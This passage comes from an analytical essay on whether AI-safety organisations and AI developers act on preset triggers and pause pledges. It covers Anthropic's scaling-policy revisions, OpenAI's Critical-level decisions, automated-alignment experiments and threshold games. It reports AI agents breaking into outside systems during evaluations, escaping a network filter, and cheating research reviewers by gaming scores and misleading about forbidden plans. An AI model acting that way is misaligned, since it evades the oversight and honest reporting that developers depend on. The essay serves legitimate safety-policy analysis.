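This is good evidence that generalist engineers can move quickly when their managers can order it and they already know the company's systems, but weaker evidence that they will move to the right problems. While Anthropic was strengthening its internal systems, its models broke into real computer systems during tests run by outside evaluators. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, the first of these incidents happened in April and nobody noticed for about three months. The engineers had gone to the weaknesses that managers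 already knew about, and Anthropic acknowledges that its effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

Once Anthropic knew, it again responded quickly. Within about a month, it had built and deployed a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. Unlike the 40-person organisation, Anthropic didn't have to persuade another company to install anything.

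### Whether AI labour makes switching easier

AI systems might do some of the work that would otherwise need retrained specialists. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this with AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to find ways of training small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour:

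- sycophancy: giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks: obeying a harmful request disguised by an attacker
- prompt injection: following instructions hidden in material the model is processing
- power seeking: acting covertly or harmfully to gain an unnecessary advantage
- deception: stating something it privately knows to be false
- hallucination: making claims that a source doesn't support
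- social bias: letting someone's demographic group determine what it writes
- privacy violation: revealing personal information inappropriately
- reward hacking: exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty: answering confidently when it doesn't know

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, chose a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. They could see each other's results, but not the test questions. The score for each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

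gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model behaved well in 60% of cases and training raised that to 70%, the method closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

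For all ten failures, the top-ranked method improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never worked on. The gains also held when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

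Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the humans had one attempt and couldn't improve their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. The participants may not have been the strongest researchers in the field. At about $4 an hour each, five agents would cost up to $960 for 48 hours, not counting the computing power for training. Eight hours of a participant's time cost $1,200, so the agents were cheap mainly because a similar sum bought far more attempts.

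Surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. The agents could switch from research on deception to research on privacy with a new briefing and a literature search, whereas a person might need months. But somebody had to build the benchmarks first. Agents have nothing to work towards if nobody has described the danger, and each attempt would take much longer if a failure appeared only after days of work.

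AI labour could still raise *m* a lot for a project with a clear test. Suppose the 40-person organisation spends five of its nine months writing and testing the monitoring tool and four persuading a company to install it. If AI makes the technical work five times as fast, the project takes 4 + 5/5 = 5 months, which would fit within seven months of warning. The project would still take at least four months, however fast the programming became, because AI wouldn't have shortened the persuasion.

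### When the errors are hard to see

AI systems used as researchers may be least trustworthy when people need them most. Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even without trying to sabotage anything.

They are concerned with tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is judging how much a model's honesty in an experiment reveals about what it would do if it could seize power. Nobody can safely find out by letting it try. In most sciences later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but here the first clear sign of a mistake could be a catastrophe.

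Human researchers also make mistakes on these tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to spot because developers train AI to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers miss. They also expect some errors to be unlike human ones. For instance, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

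Copies of one AI model may also share errors. If three independent studies each have a 10% chance of missing a fault, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If copies of one model carry out all three studies and share a blind spot, that chance could be close to 10%, and even many reassuring results would provide little more evidence than one.

In Anthropic's experiment, Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating by agents in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the cheating methods became a reported result. That is reassuring about agents that weren't trying hard to avoid detection, in a setting with good tests, but Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

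One possible answer is to have a weaker, better-understood AI work on a stronger one. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the Sonnet 5 agents had been optimising for that audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The result also doesn't show that a weaker AI could find aims that a stronger one was hiding.

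The 40-person organisation could reasonably rely on AI to adapt its monitoring code to a new model, because engineers can plant known bad actions and count how many the code catches. It would be much riskier to rely on AI to judge whether the model was safe to release. During a fast takeover, the staff would have the least time to check either kind of work, and the AI helping them might be the same kind of system they were worried about.

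### What keeps its value if the danger is slower

Nobody seems to have measured carry-over directly. When the Agent Foundations team left MIRI, a commenter discussing MIRI's strategy proposed a table sorting projects by whether they would be valuable with or without a pause in AI development. This is close to the question the board faces, but the commenter didn't fill in the table.

How much safety work carries over to a slower danger also depends on what that danger is. Anthropic's engineers reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights and blocked outgoing traffic from the company's computing clusters by default. Those protections would be useful if misaligned AI systems gained power over ten years instead of ten weeks, because the systems might still try to escape. They would help much less if people were willingly handing decisions to AI.

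Skills probably keep most of their value in either case. Engineers who have studied how agents misbehave can help an inspectorate write its tests. The tests keep less of their value because they need revising as models improve. Chen and colleagues' training methods worked on somewhat larger models, but nobody knows whether the gains would last through extensive further training.

Code written for one company's systems may go out of date fastest. Anthropic retired old infrastructure and shared internal services during its 2026 security effort, and outside software that depended on them would have needed rewriting. Emergency contacts can leave just as quickly, as the departures from OpenAI show.

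Work can also prove useful for something other than its original purpose. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are still powerful tools for discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones.

The board could estimate *r*, the carry-over in its model, by dividing the monitoring work into parts. The numbers here are invented.

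| Product of the work | Share of its value in a fast takeover | Share kept if the danger is slow | Contribution to *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff skills | 30% | 90% | 0.27 |
| Code | 40% | 30% | 0.12 |
| Relationships with companies | 30% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.60 |

The research director put *r* at 0.8, but even if skills and relationships kept all their value, *r* would be only 0.72. With a 25% chance of a fast takeover and the original guesses for the other quantities, committing becomes the better plan once *r* is above about 0.74, so 0.72 falls just short. To justify committing, she would have to show that the code matters less than assumed in the table, or that an inspectorate could use more of it.

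### Records and trials that would give better estimates

Organisations could make cases like MIRI's much more informative by recording when the evidence appeared, when leaders decided, when the first people moved, and when those people produced something useful. They should also record what they dropped. The published cases probably make switching look easier than it is, because an organisation that collapses halfway through is less likely to write about it. Training programmes could also report how many of their fellows were doing useful independent work after six months and after a year.

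The 40-person organisation could measure its *m* with a drill. In 2027 the board could pick three researchers who had spent two days a month on the monitoring code and three who hadn't, and ask each, without notice, to adapt the software to a newly released model. If the trained researchers finished in two weeks and the others took eight, the training would look worthwhile. With only six people, a small difference would mean very little, but other organisations could repeat the drill.

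A fairer test of AI labour would give human researchers as many scored attempts as the agents, with weeks to use them. A separate trial could test the objection by Bowkis and colleagues. Experienced reviewers would read safety studies by humans and by AI, some containing errors known to the organisers, who would compare how many the reviewers missed in the human studies and in the AI studies. The trial would need to include errors that AI had actually made, since errors invented by humans might be too easy for other humans to find.

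To test how much of its monitoring work carries over to slower dangers, the organisation could list everything it expects the work to produce and predict which parts people working on those dangers will use. Two years later, an outsider could check who had used those parts. If staff recorded their predictions in January 2027, they would have an answer in January 2029, with nearly a year of funding left.

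## Whether agreed triggers are acted on

An organisation can get a clear signal, have trained researchers ready to move, and still do nothing because its director wants to wait another month. In the model of the board's choice, *b* is the chance that the organisation carries out the response it agreed on, originally guessed to be 0.7. With the original guesses for the other quantities, raising *b* from 0.4 to 1 increases the break-even probability only from 0.31 to 0.36. If *q* and *m* are both 0.9, the same change increases it from 0.37 to 0.68. A board therefore loses the most by ignoring its triggers when it has good evidence and mobile staff.

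### Why organisations keep projects going

Companies often justify a risky project by saying they can drop it later. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that many of them won't. A financial option has an expiry date, and its holder can look up its market price but can't change it. A research project usually has no expiry date, and its manager can always try something else. If a new technology misses a target, the team has learned only that it couldn't reach the target with that much time and money. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure".

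The 40-person organisation could easily run into this problem. Under its first trigger, it would move six researchers off monitoring software if no leading AI company had signed an agreement by 30 September 2027. On that day the research director might truthfully report that two companies were still interested, and nobody could prove that they would never sign.

Incentives make people even less likely to act on a trigger. An executive with 20 projects can end one without much harm to themselves, but doing so may end the career of that project's manager. People also dislike admitting failure and tend to put more money into projects they have already funded. At one technology firm, managers told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally decided to end but kept reprieving.

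Adner and Levinthal's remedy is for the firm to specify at the start what the project may try, which milestones it must reach and when it ends. The drawback of this rigidity is that failed projects often produce something useful that nobody planned for. If the monitoring team discovered in August 2027 that insurers wanted its software, the trigger would still require the team to disband in September.

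They also doubt that a whole firm can bind itself in this way. Executives can hold a project team to a deadline, but new information may give the executives good reasons to change their own plans, and nobody above them can object. An AI developer's promise to pause has this weakness, since the people who would have to obey it can usually rewrite it.

The argument is mostly theoretical. Adner and Levinthal predict that firms with strict rules will abandon projects earlier and more often, but they didn't test this. Kogut and Kulatilaka replied in *Real options pricing and organizations* (2004) that organisations invent rules of thumb to counter biases, because ignoring option-like investments is costly. Adner and Levinthal answered in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that their critics had treated the difficulty as merely one of implementation and overlooked what firms give up when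 they stop projects efficiently.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

A pause in AI development also depends on what rivals do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied a similar problem in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. They had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten, without telling them that the research was about climate treaties.

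Each player had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Each player received €0.05 for every chip the group bought. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players first proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but they were free to break their pledges.

If everyone bought 15 chips, each player spent €6, received €7.50 and finished with €32.50. If nobody bought any, each finished with €16.

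Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss. Half of the 20 didn't know exactly how large the loss would be, but this made no significant difference. For another 20 groups, a computer picked the threshold at random, between 100 and 200 chips, after everyone had paid, and all 20 suffered the loss. Players in these groups proposed higher targets than players in the other groups and pledged about 16 chips each, but bought only about eight.

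If the threshold is exactly 150 and everyone else buys 15 chips, a player who skips five of the €1 chips saves €5 and loses €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. The chip costs €1, and that reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the ordinary payment. The group as a whole gains €2 from the chip, so each player would prefer that someone else buy it.

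In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg asked how precisely players had to know the threshold. For someone who cares only about their own money, buying the last expensive chips makes sense if:

€15 ÷ (width of the range) + €0.05 ≥ €1

This holds when the range is no wider than about 15.8 chips. Cooperation should therefore survive when the range is 145 to 155 and collapse when it is 140 to 160. They tested this prediction with 500 students, 100 for each version of the game.

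| Where the threshold could be | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

These players knew the range from the start, but real warnings tend to arrive partway through. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played ten rounds in groups of six. Some groups unexpectedly received a better estimate of the threshold before the sixth round. An estimate accurate to within 10% increased cooperation and made the loss less likely, though not reliably. An estimate accurate to within 30% didn't have that effect.

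Students playing for a few euros are a poor stand-in for executives or ministers. The players also agreed that the danger was real, while AI developers and governments disagree about that. But the experiments show a problem that careful drafting can't remove. Companies can agree on a precise line, such as a test score, but nobody knows how close it is to the real danger. Going slightly past the line probably won't cause a catastrophe, so fear of one gives each company little reason to stop exactly there. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend giving countries other reasons to cooperate. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did this by restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

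### Anthropic's thresholds since 2023

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its announcement, in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, acknowledged that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its ability to protect them. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times, including five between February and July 2026.

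The first missed commitments were small. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that its tests in one field weren't designed to establish the required safety buffer. It judged the added risk to be minimal. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests to six months and dropped the numerical buffer, explaining that frequent testing had crowded out thorough testing and that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but a longer interval requires an earlier warning. If a company needs six months to finish its security work and tests every six months, it needs a warning level 12 months' progress below the danger, compared with nine months' if it tests every three.

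The same revision downgraded a threshold for AI that could copy itself and survive independently. Reaching the threshold would originally have required stronger protections, but after the revision it would only prompt more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that the level of ability it had first chosen wasn't dangerous enough to require those protections.

The clearest case of a company acting on a trigger came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had promised to apply a set of protections called ASL-3 to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It couldn't rule out that Opus 4 could do this, so it applied the protections, which included filters against dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights.

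Eight days before that release, however, Anthropic had amended the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued that misuse by many outside users was a bigger danger than theft by a few employees. That may well be right, but the change invites suspicion because Anthropic made it just before it had to meet the standard.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model past the threshold once the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. It also left some room to continue if a standard proved too hard to meet. A reader's comment on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* pointed out that Anthropic could then use "interim measures", apparently without having to inform its board first, though it had to do so for other major safety decisions.

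Anthropic had another threshold for models that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to write a detailed case showing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful aims. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than its predecessor, and so did some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

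### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it couldn't commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place, but didn't lower any of its existing protections. One security standard, intended to withstand very well-resourced attackers, became a recommendation to the industry.

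Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

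Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, although that is one of the situations where a pause might matter most. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but doesn't promise to.

Anthropic has also had trouble defining the AI research threshold, which it conceded "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February it asked whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April it clarified that this meant progress in AI's overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold wouldn't count as crossed if progress was constant or slowing, even if it would have been much slower without AI.

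Part of the July definition requires progress at double the earlier rate. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, with a confidence interval extending well above and below 2. Anthropic would also have to judge whether AI was the cause and whether progress was likely to accelerate further. A company could defend either answer on whether the definition had been met. Barrett and Dannenberg's players stopped cooperating when the range of uncertainty was much narrower than this.

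### OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, the highest of which is Critical. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI needed safeguards for capabilities at this level during development as well as before release. It had to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, the first time it had placed any model at that level. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced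 hacking requests.

The preset level seems to have affected what OpenAI did. It acted on a suspicion nearly four weeks before the release and held back the most dangerous capabilities. The release still went ahead, because the framework allows a company to release a model if its safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI itself decided that they were. The case is therefore evidence that a trigger can change how a company releases a model, but little evidence about whether one can make it give up a release it wants.

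The framework's influence is also hard to separate from the shock of the attack on Hugging Face. Less than three weeks before its August announcement, OpenAI had learned that its own agents were probably responsible. Axios reported later that month that the company would rewrite its safety rules because of the attack. Without it, OpenAI might have applied the same level less cautiously.

### The pauses of 2026

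OpenAI and Anthropic stopped other work in 2026 too, mostly after something had gone wrong.

| Company and month | What happened first | What the company stopped | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack and concern about Astra's hacking ability | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | Mainly the incident, perhaps partly the preset level |
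| Anthropic, August | Its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier kinds of training for several weeks | The incidents |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | The incident |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests | The public release planned for October | Judgement about test results |

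Press Trust of India linked OpenAI's September pause to the agent that got past the filter, but the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. Both are incidents, so the cause in the table is the same under either account. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, and Reuters relayed the report.

These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes stop. OpenAI gave up a planned release, and both companies interrupted valuable training while their rivals could carry on. They seem to have done most of this without a published threshold requiring it. Someone who prefers judgement to preset triggers could argue that sensible people responded well to events that nobody had written a rule for.

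But judgement after an incident only helps if an incident happens and leaves time to respond. OpenAI didn't trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until a week after the attack had ended. In a fast takeover, people might be unable to do anything about incidents after the first serious one. The companies also decided for themselves when to start again. In September OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which leaves the decision to the people who most want to resume.

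OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 because of a bad result on a test of whether the model stayed within its limits. The company could turn that judgement into a trigger by publishing the test and the failure rate that would rule out releasing the next model.

### Whether companies should be free to change their triggers

Defenders of Anthropic's revisions can point to thresholds that were in the wrong place. If the company had kept its original rule about AI that can copy itself, it might have devoted scarce security effort to a capability it no longer considered dangerous at that level. A company that could never correct such mistakes would probably set its thresholds too high from the start.

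Anthropic dropped the pause pledge mainly because it thought acting alone might not reduce risk. If a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who said it made no sense to make promises alone while competitors raced ahead.

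Whether this is right depends on how likely a rival is to take the lead. Suppose the careful company's next model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a pause would cut this to 2%, and a careless rival that got there first would create a 15% chance. If *x* is the chance that the rival overtakes during the pause, the risk with a pause is:

2% × (1 − *x*) + 15% × *x*

This is less than 5% as long as *x* is below about 23%. The pause is worthwhile with a long lead but makes things worse in a close race. The numbers are invented and leave out the possibility that a pause would persuade governments or rivals to act. Still, they suggest that tying a pledge to the size of a company's lead isn't just an excuse.

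Critics reply that Anthropic didn't present the original pledge that way. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic could have written it into the policy if the commitment had always depended on what other companies did. The commenter calls the move from an unconditional promise to a conditional one a massive change. Employees, donors and officials may have relied on the earlier promise. A commenter on the original announcement had warned, in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, that the policy didn't strictly require a pause and that Anthropic probably wouldn't pause until its safeguards were sufficient.

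The timing strengthens the criticism, because Anthropic gave up the pledge just as it was finding it hard to show that its models were below an important threshold. If companies loosen a trigger whenever a model comes near it, the trigger never takes effect. There is no proof that Anthropic dropped the pledge to avoid having to act on it, and the competitive problem it describes is real. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company loosened a trigger because it learned something or because it was unwilling to follow through.

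In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi says he thinks Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments, but he gives it credit for honesty. He thinks breaking a commitment openly in advance is better than breaking it silently later or quietly changing the policy just before a release. An open change at least warns governments that they can't rely on the company to stop on its own.

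Some critics go further and propose "retroactive" if-then commitments, based on what people in 2020 would have agreed should lead to a pause. One likely example is an AI system that seemed to deceive its makers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done this, or come close, so these critics want companies to pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed and the companies have put them in place. They think a model that looks potentially dangerous should be enough to justify a pause, even if it's unclear whether the model has met the agreed condition.

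Imagining what triggers people would have set in 2020 is a good way to notice how far standards have drifted. Behaviour that would have alarmed people then now appears in routine test reports, and people get used to it. But nobody made those commitments in 2020, and someone who already wants a pause can easily imagine a threshold that models have since crossed. People have also learned more since then, and deceptive behaviour in an artificial test may be less dangerous than it sounded before anyone had seen it. Anthropic came to a similar view of its self-copying threshold.

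A fairer version would use only thresholds that companies had published. Whenever Anthropic released a model, it could report how the model would have fared under every earlier version of its policy. If the 2023 version would have required a pause and the current one didn't, the company would have to explain what it had learned in between. That would let it correct mistakes without hiding how much it had relaxed the policy.

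### What makes a trigger more likely to hold

A trigger is harder to evade if people can measure it. Anthropic followed its ASL-3 rule in 2025 even though nobody had a precise measurement, because it had agreed to act when it could no longer rule the danger out. That reverses the burden of proof, so uncertainty leads to protection instead of delay. The AI research threshold has no comparable rule, and Anthropic has to determine that a model has crossed it.

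The 40-person organisation's trigger about company agreements is stronger than either, because anyone can check whether a signed agreement exists on 30 September 2027. Its trigger about the speed of AI progress requires two evaluators to report a factor of 3 or more. The board could instead follow the ASL-3 rule's approach and start the response when evaluators can no longer rule out a factor of 3.

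It also helps if someone else decides whether the trigger applies. Semafor reports that an Anthropic board member compared the old policy to tying the company to the mast. That works in the *Odyssey* because Odysseus's crew has orders to ignore him when he begs to be untied. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must also approve if the argument relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

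Outside reviewers have some influence, but if they think a model is too dangerous, they can only say so. They must examine Anthropic's risk report if it covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. They can't have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. In April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request a review and approve the choice of reviewers.

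The 40-person organisation's funders could go further and hold back part of its 2029 money until an outsider confirmed that the board had either followed its triggers or explained in public why it hadn't. This would address Adner and Levinthal's worry that nobody holds the people at the top to their rules.

People are more likely to begin a response if the first step doesn't require a large sacrifice. Applying the ASL-3 protections and writing a sabotage report took real work, but neither required Anthropic to give up a model. Dividing a response into stages has a little experimental support. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier climate game in which adding an intermediate target halfway through the game modestly increased the chance that groups reached the final one. However, an organisation might take all the steps that require little sacrifice and then stop, so the 40-person organisation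 should also set dates for the steps that require more.

A clause that makes a promise depend on what rivals do removes the best excuse for breaking it, that keeping it would only help someone worse. But if the clause is vague, it creates another excuse. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead applies only if there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up, which is hard to get because companies keep their best models secret. An outside body with access to several companies could check how close competitors are, which is one reason for the monitoring that signatories of the July letter asked for. Until such a body exists, a company could at least state what it would count as clear evidence.

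Laws can penalize developers for breaking their safety commitments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

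SB 53 would make it illegal for a developer to ignore a trigger quietly, but it leaves the developer free to choose a weak trigger or to replace a strong one. The maximum penalty is also small for a company that has spent billions on a model. Such a law might discourage firm promises, because a company can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. A stronger law would set some thresholds itself, or require a regulator's consent before a developer could relax a threshold that a model was close to crossing.

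### What would show that triggers work

The best single piece of evidence would be a company carrying out a preset response that hurt its business. Suppose a model crosses a published threshold, the policy requires a delay of several months, and rivals continue. Sceptics would have to raise their estimate of *b* considerably if the company waited, and defenders would have to lower theirs if it rewrote the threshold that month. The cases so far are less informative because the preset responses did little harm to the company's business, or an incident had already frightened the company.

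Researchers could also collect every trigger that AI developers have published and record its wording, who judged whether it had been met, when a model came close, and what the company did. They should include triggers that companies removed before any model reached them, since otherwise the record would overstate how often companies act on their triggers. There are only a few large developers, so the record couldn't separate the effect of an outside judge from that of a legal penalty, but it would show how often companies change a threshold in the few months before it would apply.

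Safety funders could run a randomized experiment on smaller decisions. They could give 30 of 60 research grants a stopping rule with a date, a measurement and an outside judge, and give the other 30 ordinary annual reviews. After three years, the funders would count how many projects in each group had stopped or changed direction, and how long that took. Reviewers who didn't know which group a project belonged to would judge whether each decision had been right.

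If Adner and Levinthal are correct, the projects with strict rules should stop earlier and more often, and some of those stopped should turn out to have deserved more time. With 30 grants in each group, the funders would have a fair chance of detecting a difference as large as 60% versus 30%, but would probably miss a small one. The experiment would give the 40-person organisation a better figure for *b* than 0.7, which is only a guess, but it wouldn't show what a company would do with a model worth billions.
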